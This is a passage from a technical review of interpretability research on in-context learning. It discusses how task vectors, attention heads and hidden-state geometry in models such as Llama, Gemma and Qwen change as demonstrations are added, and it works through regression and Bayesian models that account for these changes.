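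Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified transformer with one attention head and two possible tasks. Their training objective penalizes errors, long vectors and abrupt changes in the output. Any optimal solution that beats chance maps all clear demonstrations of a task to the same vector and gives ambiguous demonstrations less attention than clear ones in the same prompt. Demonstrations in this model cannot exchange information, so the theorem may explain the initial preference but not the rise from 32% to 61%.

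### What each addition example contributes

For add-k tasks, Hu and colleagues measured what a single demonstration contributes to the output of the strongest of the three main heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They split this output into its terms α_t O V z_t and projected each term onto the six-dimensional subspace that encodes k.

One experiment used prompts in which every demonstration has a different offset, such as "5 → 8" followed by "20 → 27". In the plotted prompt, both the attention weight and the strength of the signal peaked at the output tokens. Each signal best matched the task vector for its own demonstration's offset, so the signal at 8 would point toward "add 3" and the one at 27 toward "add 7". The head therefore reads the offset, y − x, mostly at the output token y, where the model must already have combined the two numbers.

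Next, they examined ordinary prompts, in which all five demonstrations have the same offset. They measured how strongly the signal at each output token pointed toward the correct k, then correlated these strengths across 100 prompts for each of the ten pairs of positions. Averaged over the 30 offsets, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 and the positive ones to 0.27.

These correlations are large. Suppose the five signals have equal variance σ². If they were independent, their sum would have a variance of 5σ². With pairwise correlations that total −1.74, the variance is (5 − 2 × 1.74)σ², or about 1.5σ². The lowest possible total is −2.5, which would make the sum constant.

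Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later demonstrations tend to push against a noisy signal from an earlier one, but they leave the mechanism open. Competition for attention cannot explain the correlations, because the measure leaves out the attention weights. The inputs are random, so the most likely link between the signals is information that later demonstrations pick up from earlier ones. But the measure records only the strength of the correct signal, not the direction of an error, so it could also be that a later demonstration adds less when earlier ones have already given a strong signal. Putting a wrong output in one demonstration would help decide between these explanations, because if self-correction is at work, later signals should shift away from the error.

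### Finding the labels and choosing between them

The heads that write to the last token differ in function. Haolin Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish task recognition, identifying the possible labels, from task learning, working out which label goes with which input. They describe both in terms of a "task subspace", the span of the labels' unembedding vectors. "Label subspace" is a clearer name, because this span is different from the span of differences between task vectors.

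Suppose the unembedding vectors of "positive", "negative" and "the" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A hidden state of (1, 1, 5) makes the model predict "the". A task-recognition head that adds (6, 6, 0) changes the state to (7, 7, 5), which is at a much smaller angle to the label subspace. Both labels now score higher than "the", but they are tied. A task-learning head that adds (1, −1, 0) then changes the state to (8, 6, 5), so the model predicts "positive". This last step rotates the state within the label subspace and hardly changes the angle between the state and that subspace.

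Haolin Yang and colleagues scored each head for task recognition by the length of its output's projection onto the label subspace. They scored it for task learning by how much of that projection favours the correct label over the others. They removed the top 3% of heads of each kind from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the task-recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the task-learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

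Two experiments support the division between task-recognition and task-learning heads. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no mapping to learn, removing task-learning heads had little effect. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing task-recognition heads had little effect. They regard the second result as confirmation because the label space had changed. But if task-recognition heads could recognize any set of labels from the demonstrations, removing them should still have mattered, so they may be tied to the meanings of ordinary labels.

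Summing the outputs of task-recognition heads over many prompts gives a good task vector for classification, while doing the same with task-learning heads gives a weaker one. One likely reason is that a task-learning head pushes toward "positive" for some queries and "negative" for others, and these pushes cancel in the sum. Vectors from task-learning heads worked better than those from task-recognition heads for writing film reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed set of labels.

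### One distilled demonstration

Dong and colleagues conjecture instead that a task vector works like a single demonstration, formed as a linear combination of the original ones. They derive this in linear transformers, which use inner products as attention weights without exponentiating them.

The tasks are random linear maps y = Wx, where x and y are vectors and W is an unknown matrix. Up to a constant, the best prediction that one layer can make for a query x_q is

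ŷ = W′x_q, with W′ = Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

Each demonstration adds one term to the estimate W′. Dong and colleagues then consider prompts with a separate position for the arrow between x and y. They prove that the training loss has critical points (settings of the weights where its gradient vanishes) at which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at each arrow:

(x̄, ȳ) = (Σ_i β_i x_i, Σ_i β_i y_i)

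Because the task is linear, ȳ = Wx̄, so this sum is itself a correct demonstration. The proof does not guarantee that training finds such a solution, but the weights of the small trained models had the predicted structure.

Moving (x̄, ȳ) into a prompt without demonstrations gives the model the estimate W′ = ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie along ȳ. Suppose the task is to swap two coordinates, and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Kept separate, the two demonstrations together give exactly the right matrix. Their sum is the single demonstration (1, 1) → (1, 1), which gives a matrix that maps (1, 0) to (1, 1), a vector that points halfway between the two demonstrated outputs.

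More generally, no rank-one matrix can map x to y and y back to x unless y = x or y = −x. Both outputs would have to lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c, and going there and back multiplies x by c², which must equal 1. Dong and colleagues therefore predict that one vector will fail on tasks that mix a mapping with its inverse. Besides switching the case of letters, they tested this in Llama 7B on other two-way tasks, with ten demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent:

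| Two-way task | Demonstrations | One task vector |
|---|---|---|
| English–French | 54 | 35 |
| English–Italian | 70 | 47 |
| Present–past tense | 52 | 33 |
| Singular–plural | 76 | 51 |
| Antonyms | 83 | 73 |
| Copying letters | 100 | 98 |

The vector retains about two-thirds of the accuracy on the first four tasks, and much more on antonyms and copying. Dong and colleagues match copying with y = x and antonyms with y = −x. The model also does poorly on several of the two-way tasks when it is given demonstrations instead of the vector, so the vector does not cause all of the errors.

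The rank-one limit cannot apply literally to language models. If all outputs lay along one direction, a single vector could not produce both "Paris" and "Rome", yet models given a task vector name capitals well. A language model has stored facts and nonlinear layers that the linear model lacks. The failures on two-way tasks are also compatible with a looser version of the conjecture, because a single demonstration such as "a → A" does not show whether the task is to capitalize or to switch case. The paper's published version, from 2026, is closer to this looser conjecture. Dong and colleagues now call the idea "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describe the vector as one demonstration distilled from the originals.

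In their linear transformers, a task vector performs about as well as one demonstration. Their results for Llama 13B allow a similar comparison, with vectors from ten-shot prompts and accuracy in percent:

| Type of task | One demonstration | One task vector | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69.5 | 68.8 | 78.8 |
| Algorithmic | 73.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Translation | 57.8 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
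| Linguistic | 56.2 | 85.2 | 76.8 |
| Two-way | 44.8 | 50.7 | 56.5 |

On most of these tasks, the vector helps more than a single ordinary demonstration does, which fits the idea of distillation. If each vector acts like a demonstration, several should work better than one. Dong and colleagues tested this by replacing the hidden states at every arrow of a four-shot prompt with vectors from different prompts. Accuracy on two-way tasks rose slightly, from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5% with several.

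A vector that stores a demonstration should look different from one that stores a rule. In the linear theory, the vector holds x̄ and ȳ separately, and the rule appears only when a later layer uses both. But in Llama 3 8B, the signals that Hu and colleagues measured for addition already match y − x before they reach the last token, so the vector seems to hold the rule itself, at least for that task.

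## What changes in the vectors as demonstrations are added?

Demonstrations could separate tasks by moving the average vectors of different tasks apart or by reducing the scatter around each average. Researchers have found signs of both, but in representations of different things: the country a place name belongs to, the relation that the demonstrations illustrate, the label of a sentence, and a map that the model must infer from the prompt. Only the relation is a latent task, so much of this work is only indirect evidence about task vectors.

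### Puzzles with an unstated country

In the prompt "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", each pair is a city and its country's capital. The answer is Ottawa, because Oshawa is in Canada, but the prompt never mentions countries. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* reports experiments with such puzzles on Gemma 2 27B. The inputs are cities, universities or landmarks from more than 40 countries, and the outputs are capitals or international calling codes. The model needs more demonstrations for these puzzles than for one-step questions, but it is highly accurate with 20.

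The model might map Oshawa to Canada and then Canada to its capital, Ottawa, or it might map Oshawa directly to Ottawa. To distinguish these possibilities, Hong and colleagues patched the outputs of attention heads at the last token between prompts that call for different kinds of answer. For example, the answer to "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," is 1, Canada's calling code, and the answer to "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," is Rome. If a head's output in the first prompt represents Canada, copying it into the second should make the model answer "Ottawa", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. Hong and colleagues call this the type-corrected answer.

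This design avoids the main weakness of the relation swaps in Llama 3 8B, where the patch may have carried the answer itself. Here, the patch is unlikely to carry "Ottawa" because the answer to the first prompt is a calling code, and Hong and colleagues checked that the model gives very little probability to capitals on such prompts.

They patched heads in pairs, because Gemma's heads share some of their computation in groups, and one pair in layer 24 had by far the strongest effect. With 20 demonstrations, patching it from a university prompt with calling codes into a city prompt with capitals put the type-corrected answer among the model's top ten at least 73% of the time. It became the top answer more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Other combinations gave similar results:

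| Patched from | Patched into | Pairs of heads | Type-corrected answer in top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, calling code | City, capital | 1 | 73 |
| University, calling code | Landmark, capital | 1 | 69 |
| City, calling code | Landmark, capital | 1 | 66 |
| City, calling code | University, capital | 2 | 64 |
| Landmark, calling code | University, capital | 2 | 59 |

The second pair, in layer 35, also represents the country. Doubling the strength of the patched output often improved the result, but quadrupling it sometimes made the result worse. Puzzles about companies, such as going from a product to the city where its maker is headquartered, gave weaker evidence of the same process. In those puzzles, six pairs of heads represent the company.

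Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, separate prompts by the kind of answer. Their outputs differ between capitals and calling codes but hardly depend on the country. These outputs change little when the answers in the demonstrations are shuffled, so that the prompt shows only what kind of word should come next. The model therefore seems to combine "Canada" from one set of heads with "capital" from another.

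### From two demonstrations to twenty

The patch works much less well in short prompts. Hong and colleagues track the 30th percentile of the type-corrected answer's rank, meaning that the answer ranks no better than this in the worst 30% of cases. For the combination in the first row of the table, this rank is around 1,000 with two demonstrations, but in or near the top ten with 20.

The outputs of the layer-24 heads also change as demonstrations are added. Among prompts whose queries share a country, the cosine similarities between these outputs cluster more tightly. Among prompts with different countries, the similarities fall toward 0.2, and the two distributions overlap less.

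A reduction in noise would not produce this pattern. Suppose that each output is the sum of three perpendicular parts: a part of length s that all prompts share, a part of length c that depends on the country, and noise of length e. If the country parts of different countries are perpendicular to each other, and so is the noise in different prompts, the similarities are

same country: (s² + c²) / (s² + c² + e²)

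different countries: s² / (s² + c² + e²)

When the shared part, the country part and the noise all have length 1, the similarity is 0.67 within a country and 0.33 between countries. Halving the noise raises both, to 0.89 and 0.44. Doubling the country part instead raises the first to 0.83 and lowers the second to 0.17. Since the similarity between countries falls while the clusters within countries tighten, the country part has probably grown relative to the shared part, and the countries' averages seem to move apart in this case.

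But these are averages for countries, not tasks. "Oshawa" is enough to determine Canada, even in a prompt with no demonstrations. The demonstrations have to show that the country matters and that the answer should be its capital. So it is not surprising that Hong and colleagues find some separation between countries even with very few demonstrations, when the patch still has little effect. They conclude that the model represents the country before it uses that information properly.

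Patching may also have a weak effect in short prompts because two demonstrations don't make the task clear enough. To turn "Canada" into "Ottawa", the model has to know that the receiving prompt calls for a capital. Examining the heads that separate capitals from calling codes could test this explanation. Those heads are also closer to carrying a task vector, but the measurements at different numbers of demonstrations cover only the heads that represent the country.

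### Tighter estimates of a relation

Tang and colleagues looked at the scatter of vectors within a single task. For each of eight relations between words, they gave Llama 3 8B 50 different sets of K demonstrations, with K equal to 1, 2, 4 or 10. They then computed

Δβ_K = β_K − β_0

where β_K lists the coordinates of the hidden state within their subspace at layer 30, and β_0 lists the coordinates for the same query without demonstrations. The subtraction removes what the query contributes on its own, so Δβ_K is the change that the demonstrations cause.

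With one demonstration, these changes are widely scattered, so the estimate depends heavily on which example is in the prompt. The scatter shrinks as K grows, with most of the visible shrinkage between one and four demonstrations and less between four and ten.

Tang and colleagues plot two relations. As demonstrations are added, the vectors for "official language" contract from a broad cloud around a fairly stable centre, while the centre of the vectors for "created in" moves considerably. Averaging many one-shot vectors for "created in" would therefore not reproduce the ten-shot vectors, so the difference between them is not just noise.

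The subspace does not grow as demonstrations are added. Tang and colleagues estimated it separately from prompts with 2 to 12 demonstrations, and the number of directions stayed between 68 and 74, averaging 71 with no trend. These directions distinguish answers as well as relations, so 71 is not the dimension of the task subspace. Still, the result is evidence against each new demonstration adding its own directions.

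The experiment in which Tang and colleagues added the demonstrations' effect to a run without demonstrations suggests that the directions themselves, and not just their number, stay largely the same. It used one fixed 73-dimensional subspace for prompts of every length. With one demonstration, the part of the effect inside that subspace gave 51% accuracy, compared with 55% for the full one-shot prompt. Accuracy from this part had levelled off at about 66% by four demonstrations.

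Part of the contraction may come from the model's answers becoming more consistent, because the subspace probably contains much of the answer. With one demonstration, the model gets almost half of the queries wrong, and different demonstrations can lead to different wrong answers. With ten, more of the prompts lead to the same correct answer, which would by itself bring the vectors closer together. Measuring the scatter in the middle layers, with a dummy query, would show how much of the contraction comes from the relation rather than the answer.

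Tang and colleagues also do not report how the distances between relations change with K. Smaller clouds make relations easier to distinguish only if the distances between their centres do not shrink as fast as the clouds do.

### Why nearly parallel vectors are weak evidence

If a model's estimate of the task stabilizes as demonstrations are added, the task vector should eventually stop changing direction. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 2 7B in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, which uses function vectors to estimate how uncertain a model's answers are. They computed function vectors from prompts with 4 to 10 demonstrations and measured the cosine similarity between vectors from consecutive counts (4 and 5, 5 and 6, and so on). The similarity approached 1 as the number of demonstrations grew, from which they conclude that the vector converges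 to a stable direction.

The comparison cannot establish this, for two reasons. First, a function vector is an average over many prompts, and averaging removes most of the variation between the vectors from single prompts. Averaging over 100 prompts, for example, makes independent noise ten times smaller. Two averages can therefore be nearly parallel even if the single-prompt vectors point in widely different directions.

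Second, small changes can add up. Suppose that the nth demonstration turns the vector by 40/n degrees, always in the same direction. The fifth demonstration then turns it by 8° and the tenth by 4°, which correspond to similarities of 0.990 and 0.998. Yet the vectors for 4 and 10 demonstrations are 34° apart, with a similarity of only 0.83. By the hundredth demonstration, the vector would have turned 124° since the fourth, and it would never settle. Comparing every vector with one from a much longer prompt would be a better test.

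Chung and colleagues also examined vectors from single prompts, which they call self-function vectors. In two classification tasks, identifying the topic of a news item and the emotion in a text, these vectors were closer to the average function vector when the model answered correctly than when it was wrong. The difference was less clear in multiple-choice tasks. These results relate the scatter of single-prompt vectors to accuracy, which the comparison of averages could not do, but they do not establish that adding demonstrations reduces the scatter.

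### Better aligned labels

Haolin Yang and colleagues measured how demonstrations affect the two parts of classification accuracy, which are separability and alignment with the labels' unembedding vectors. They studied seven Llama and Gemma models on six datasets, including film reviews, questions and pairs of sentences. The results below are for Llama 2 70B.

The model's accuracy was about 80 percentage points higher with eight demonstrations than with none, but separability hardly differed, meaning that a classifier trained on the hidden states could sort positive from negative reviews almost as well without demonstrations. The model was much less accurate without them because the direction that best separated the reviews was poorly aligned with the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors.

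Part of this large gain must come from the demonstrations showing the possible answers. Without them, the model chooses from its whole vocabulary, with no indication that it should answer "positive" instead of "good". Comparing 4 demonstrations with 24 is more informative, because four examples already show what sort of label to use. Over this range, accuracy and alignment rose steadily, while separability changed very little. Choosing demonstrations similar to the query also improved alignment, and replacing the labels with symbols such as @ and # reduced it.

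Separability and alignment develop at different depths. In the early layers, separability rises quickly and alignment stays low. Later, separability levels off and alignment rises sharply. Haolin Yang and colleagues traced this to two types of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head looks for earlier places where the current token appeared and attends to what came next. At the colon after the final "Answer", for instance, it attends to the labels that followed earlier colons. They removed the top 10% of heads of each type:

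| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | – |
| Random heads | 79.1 | almost none |
| Previous-token heads | 33.1 | lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.5 | lower alignment |

Removing the induction heads eliminates almost all the benefit of the demonstrations, although the labels remain about as separable as before. Adding the outputs of these heads to runs without demonstrations raises accuracy substantially, so these outputs also work as task vectors.

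The effective dimension of the hidden states fell steadily between 4 and 24 demonstrations. This measure describes how the queries of one task are spread out, not how many directions a family of tasks needs, so the fall is compatible with the stable number of directions in Llama 3 8B. The effective dimension can also fall without any direction disappearing. If four directions have equal variance, it is 4. If the variance along one of them grows ninefold, it drops to 144/84, or about 1.7. Haolin Yang and colleagues interpret the fall as variance becoming more concentrated along the directions of the labels. When they kept only the ten directions of greatest variation and read the answer directly from intermediate layers, accuracy rose by more than 10% in some layers, so much of the discarded variation was irrelevant to the labels.

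### Why manifold capacity still rises

Kirsanov and colleagues found that demonstrations improved the separation of categories in Llama 3.1 8B. They used prompts with 1 to 40 demonstrations and measured this separation as manifold capacity, mainly for five sentiment categories. At the last token, capacity was higher with demonstrations than with the sentence alone or with a written instruction that listed the categories.

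The different measures can explain much of the disagreement with Haolin Yang and colleagues. Capacity is P/D*, where P is the number of categories and D* is roughly how many randomly chosen dimensions a linear classifier needs to separate one category from the rest. If five categories need 50 dimensions, capacity is 0.1. If demonstrations reduce this to 25, capacity doubles. A probe with access to all 4,096 dimensions could be perfect in both cases, so demonstrations can make categories easier to separate without changing the probe's accuracy.

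Both teams agree that separation does not limit accuracy. The instruction gave better accuracy than prompts with up to five demonstrations, despite its lower capacity. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on the examples chosen. Capacity hardly varied between the best and worst of these prompts, and even the worst had much higher capacity than the instruction. Consistently swapping the labels, so that joyful sentences were labeled "Anger", also left capacity about the same as with correct labels, although accuracy was low. In these cases, the categories were well separated, but the model did not turn that separation into the right word.

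Some of the change has little to do with the demonstrated task. Kirsanov and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over the words of the sentence to be classified, which come before the last token. More demonstrations raised capacity here as well, in the early to middle layers, and correct, swapped and letter labels all gave similar results. Topic-classification demonstrations also improved the separation of sentiments, though less than sentiment-classification demonstrations did. More sentences of the same kind in the prompt seem to improve the model's representation of a new one, whatever the task.

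At the last token, demonstrations of an unrelated task still raised capacity in earlier layers, but in later layers each additional demonstration lowered it. For example, as the model prepares a topic label, it keeps less of the information that separates sentiments.

### A map that the model already has

Countries and sentiments are properties of the query, so a model can represent them before it sees any demonstrations. But it can infer an offset such as "add 4" only from the demonstrations. Whether demonstrations create a representation or lead the model to use an existing one can therefore depend on what it represents. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, studied a case in which the model must build the representation from the prompt but can do so without demonstrations.

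Each square of a small grid holds a fruit. The model reads the fruits visited on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps between neighbouring squares, which is enough to work out much of the grid. It then sees a few pairs of fruits, such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second is two squares to the right of the first, and has to complete a new pair. A demonstration in this study is a whole solved puzzle of this kind with the fruits in different places, so it gives no information about where the fruits are in the final puzzle.

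Adding demonstrations improved accuracy on all five grid shapes in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, though the gains shrank as the number of demonstrations approached 32. Accuracy improved even when the demonstration grids had a different shape from the final grid.

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the model's map of the grid also improved by training linear probes on the hidden states of the fruits in the final walk. For most grids, a probe places each fruit at a point in a plane and predicts that two fruits are neighbours if their points are close together. The probes worked about equally well with anywhere from 0 to 32 demonstrations. A separate measure, based on distances in the full hidden state, also barely changed. The model apparently builds the map just as well without demonstrations.

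But a probe trained at one number of demonstrations worked less well at others, and probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Shifting all the fruits by the same vector could not cause this, because the probes use only the distances between fruits. The directions that encode those distances must have changed. The change between successive settings (0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations) became smaller as the number of demonstrations grew.

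Matsutani and colleagues call the average shift of the hidden states the "Shot Vector" and emphasize that it is nearly perpendicular to the subspace of the map. This means little on its own, because the smallest model's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions, and a random vector in that many dimensions typically makes an angle of about 88° with any given plane. The Shot Vector is also not a task vector, since it describes how the hidden states of the fruits in the walk move, not the model's representation at the last token.

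To test whether the model uses the map, they erased the differences between fruits along the probe's directions, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this many times. As a control, they erased random directions, matching both the number of dimensions and the size of the change, which is stricter than the usual random control. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger in prompts with demonstrations. In the middle and later layers, the last token also shifted some of its attention from the example pairs to the walk.

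These results support the view that demonstrations make the model use a map it already has, but they do not establish that this causes most of the improvement. A model that cannot solve the puzzle has little accuracy to lose, so erasing the map could lower accuracy noticeably only once the model begins to succeed, whatever made it succeed. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations may also teach shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the fruits. Every demonstration illustrates the same move, two squares to the right, so the model may also have formed a better task vector for that move. Erasing the map cannot rule this out, because a model with a better task vector would still need the map to make the move.

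## Why would more demonstrations sharpen the estimate?

The simplest explanation is averaging. If each demonstration gives a noisy indication of the task, combining several partly cancels the noise. Averaging can explain why vectors from the same task become more similar, but it wrongly predicts how similar vectors from different tasks should be.

### What averaging predicts

Suppose that an n-shot prompt for task k produces the vector

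h = s + t_k + (e_1 + … + e_n)/n

Here, s is the part that all prompts share, t_k is the part that depends on the task, and e_i is the error in demonstration i's contribution. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, their mean over n demonstrations has 1/n of the variance of a single error.

Let s have a squared length of 1, t_k of 4 and each error of 10, with s and the parts for different tasks all perpendicular. Dividing the expected inner product of two vectors by their expected squared length gives an approximate cosine similarity:

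same task: (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 10/n)

different tasks: 1 / (1 + 4 + 10/n)

The similarity between vectors from the same task rises from 0.33 with one demonstration to 0.71 with five and 0.91 with twenty. The similarity between vectors from different tasks also rises, from 0.07 to 0.14 and 0.18, because the shared part makes up more of each vector when there is less noise. The tasks still become easier to tell apart, because their averages stay 2.8 apart while the typical length of the error falls from 3.2 to 1.4 and 0.7.

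However, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* reports that in Gemma 2 27B, the similarity between groups of prompts (grouped by country, not task) falls as demonstrations are added. A reduction in noise alone cannot produce this drop.

### Errors that are not independent

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. If each signal has variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the variance of their sum is nσ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of average size ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

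(σ²/n) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Extra demonstrations help less when their errors are positively correlated, as might happen if all the countries in a prompt were European and their capitals shared some irrelevant feature. With ρ = 0.2, twenty demonstrations sharpen the estimate about as much as four independent ones would, and no number of them can do better than five independent ones. Negatively correlated errors cancel faster than independent errors.

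For five add-k demonstrations, the correlations in the strongest head of Llama 3 8B Instruct average about −0.17. With equal variances and weights, the mean would have 30% of the variance it would have if the signals were independent, as if the model had averaged 16 independent demonstrations. Hu and colleagues also report totals for other heads and models, which give the following values:

| Model and head | Average correlation | Variance, relative to independent signals |
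|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, strongest head | −0.17 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, second head | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, third head | −0.05 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, strongest head | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second head | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, strongest head | −0.01 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, second head | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, third head | 0.23 | 1.90 |

The second head in Qwen is the one whose output follows periodic waves, as in the Llama models. In the other two, the signals are almost uncorrelated or reinforce one another's deviations, so such cancellation is not a general property of in-context learning.

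We also cannot extend the five-shot figures to longer prompts. A variance cannot be negative, so the average correlation among n signals cannot be below −1/(n − 1). That limit is −0.25 for five demonstrations and about −0.05 for twenty. The correlations also describe only the strength of the signal for the correct offset, not errors toward a wrong one.

Equal weights are another simplification, since Wang and colleagues found that attention gives more weight to clearer demonstrations. Suppose three of ten demonstrations are clear and together receive 60% of the attention instead of an even 30%. If the other seven carry no signal and all ten are equally noisy, the uneven weights double the signal but raise the standard deviation of the noise only from 0.32 to 0.38 times that of one demonstration. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by about two-thirds.

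### Regression with a few relevant coordinates

Averaging alone does not explain why the number of demonstrations needed should depend on the size of the task subspace. Tang and colleagues connect the two with a model based on linear regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, the output is y = w·x, and the vector w defines the task. The tasks are related because every w has the form

w = Uβ

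where U is a fixed d × r matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and β is a list of r numbers. For example, house prices in different cities might depend, in different proportions, on the same three out of 1,000 recorded measurements. Then d is 1,000, r is 3, and β holds the three weights for one city. If z = Uᵀx denotes the relevant coordinates of a house, its price is β·z.

Tang and colleagues use ridge regression as a stand-in for in-context learning. It chooses the weights ŵ that minimize the average squared error on the demonstrations plus a penalty λ|ŵ|². It works with all d coordinates and uses no information about U.

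To see what goes wrong, split ŵ into weights α on the relevant coordinates and γ on the irrelevant ones. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(S₁₁ + λI)α + S₁₂γ = S₁₁β

S₂₁α + (S₂₂ + λI)γ = S₂₁β

The matrices contain average products of coordinates over the demonstrations: S₁₁ for pairs of relevant coordinates, S₂₂ for pairs of irrelevant ones, and S₁₂ and its transpose S₂₁ for mixed pairs. If the mixed products average out to zero, then γ = 0, and α equals β̂, the answer that ridge regression would give using the relevant coordinates alone. Otherwise some of the weight leaks onto irrelevant coordinates. For any set of demonstrations, the prediction is exactly

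f(x) = β̂·z + leakage

where the leakage includes every effect of γ, including its effect on α.

Suppose the input has two coordinates and only the first matters, with a weight of 2. Given the single demonstration (1, 1) → 2 and a very small penalty, ridge regression gives weights of about (1, 1), because this demonstration doesn't distinguish the two coordinates. For the query (1, −1), it predicts 0 instead of 2. After a second demonstration, (1, −1) → 2, the products of the two coordinates (1 and −1) cancel, and the weights become almost exactly (2, 0).

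### How the errors scale

Tang and colleagues prove bounds on both terms for normally distributed inputs whose relevant and irrelevant coordinates are independent. The number of demonstrations n must be at least some constant times r, and the penalty λ must shrink in proportion to 1/n. Leaving out terms that depend only on how rarely the bounds may fail,

|β̂ − β| ≤ C₁ √r / n

|leakage| ≤ C₂ (|t| + R|z|/√n) R √(r/n)

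where C₁ and C₂ are constants, t contains the query's irrelevant coordinates, and R is roughly the square root of their total variance.

The first bound falls quickly because the outputs contain no noise. With at least r demonstrations, the data normally determine β exactly, and only the penalty makes the estimate differ from it. Noise with standard deviation σ adds an error proportional to σ√(r/n), which falls at the same rate as in plain averaging. With noise, a task family with four times as many relevant coordinates therefore needs four times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy.

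The leakage is harder to keep small. If all 1,000 measurements of a house vary equally, R² is about 997, and the second bound is useless for any realistic prompt. This is mostly a limitation of ridge regression itself. With exact outputs, a tiny penalty and fewer demonstrations than coordinates, ridge regression removes on average only a fraction n/d of the initial squared error in w, or 1% for ten demonstrations. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the leakage depends on the variance of the irrelevant inputs. About r demonstrations are therefore enough only if the irrelevant inputs vary little or the estimator has U built in.

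When relevant and irrelevant coordinates are correlated, the bound on leakage has an extra term that more demonstrations do not reduce. This term comes from a conservative step in the proof. When the outputs are exact, the ridge regression weights still approach the correct ones once n is much larger than d.

The theorem is about ridge regression, and Tang and colleagues say that it does not establish how a transformer works internally. It may not cover their own prompts, because those have only 12 demonstrations and the subspace they found in Llama 3 8B has about 70 directions.

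### Starting from a prior

If an estimator has U built in, it can ignore the irrelevant coordinates and needs to infer only β. Suppose that each entry of β has a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outputs have noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives a normal distribution for β with

covariance Σ = (I + ZᵀZ/σ²)⁻¹

mean μ = ΣZᵀy/σ²

where the rows of Z are the relevant coordinates of the demonstrations and y lists their outputs. The mean is the same as β̂ if λ = σ²/n, so the penalty in ridge regression does the work of a prior.

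With one coordinate, z = 1 in every demonstration and σ² = 1, the variance is 1/(1 + n) and the mean is the average output times n/(n + 1). If the true β is 3 and the first output is 4, the estimate is 2, only halfway from 0 to that output, because one noisy output is no more reliable than the prior.

| Demonstrations | Remaining uncertainty (variance) | Variance of estimates across prompts | Factor applied to the average |
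|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The middle columns measure different things. With no demonstrations, uncertainty is highest, yet every prompt gives the same estimate. So the contraction that Tang and colleagues observed in hidden states from different prompts, between one and ten demonstrations, does not directly measure the model's uncertainty.

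The growing factor in the last column also offers a way out of the problem with averaging. In the earlier example, each error had 2.5 times the squared length of the task part. If both are spread evenly over the same few directions, a Bayesian estimate multiplies the averaged signal by n/(n + 2.5). Leaving the shared part unchanged gives these cosine similarities:

| Demonstrations | Same task, averaging | Different tasks, averaging | Same task, Bayesian | Different tasks, Bayesian |
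|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

Both accounts predict the same final estimate, but only the Bayesian one predicts that vectors for different tasks become less similar as demonstrations are added, as they do in Gemma. With few demonstrations, the estimate stays close to the prior mean, so the part shared across tasks dominates every vector. The task-specific part grows with more demonstrations.

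Ordinary attention could produce such a factor without explicitly calculating probabilities. A head's attention weights add up to 1 over all tokens. If the tokens outside the demonstrations always attract as much attention as 2.5 demonstrations, the n demonstrations together get a share of n/(n + 2.5). Whether heads in language models work this way is an open question.

### Two checks in Llama 3 8B

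In the regression model, changes in irrelevant directions should have little effect. Tang and colleagues tested something similar by adding noise to hidden states on prompts that the model had originally answered correctly. When the noise was about twice as long as the hidden state, accuracy fell to just over 20% if the noise lay inside their 73-dimensional subspace, and to about two-thirds if it lay outside or was spread over all directions.

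The comparison exaggerates the difference, because noise of a fixed length is about seven times stronger in each direction when confined to 73 dimensions than when spread over the other 4,023. Noise in 73 random dimensions would have been a better control.

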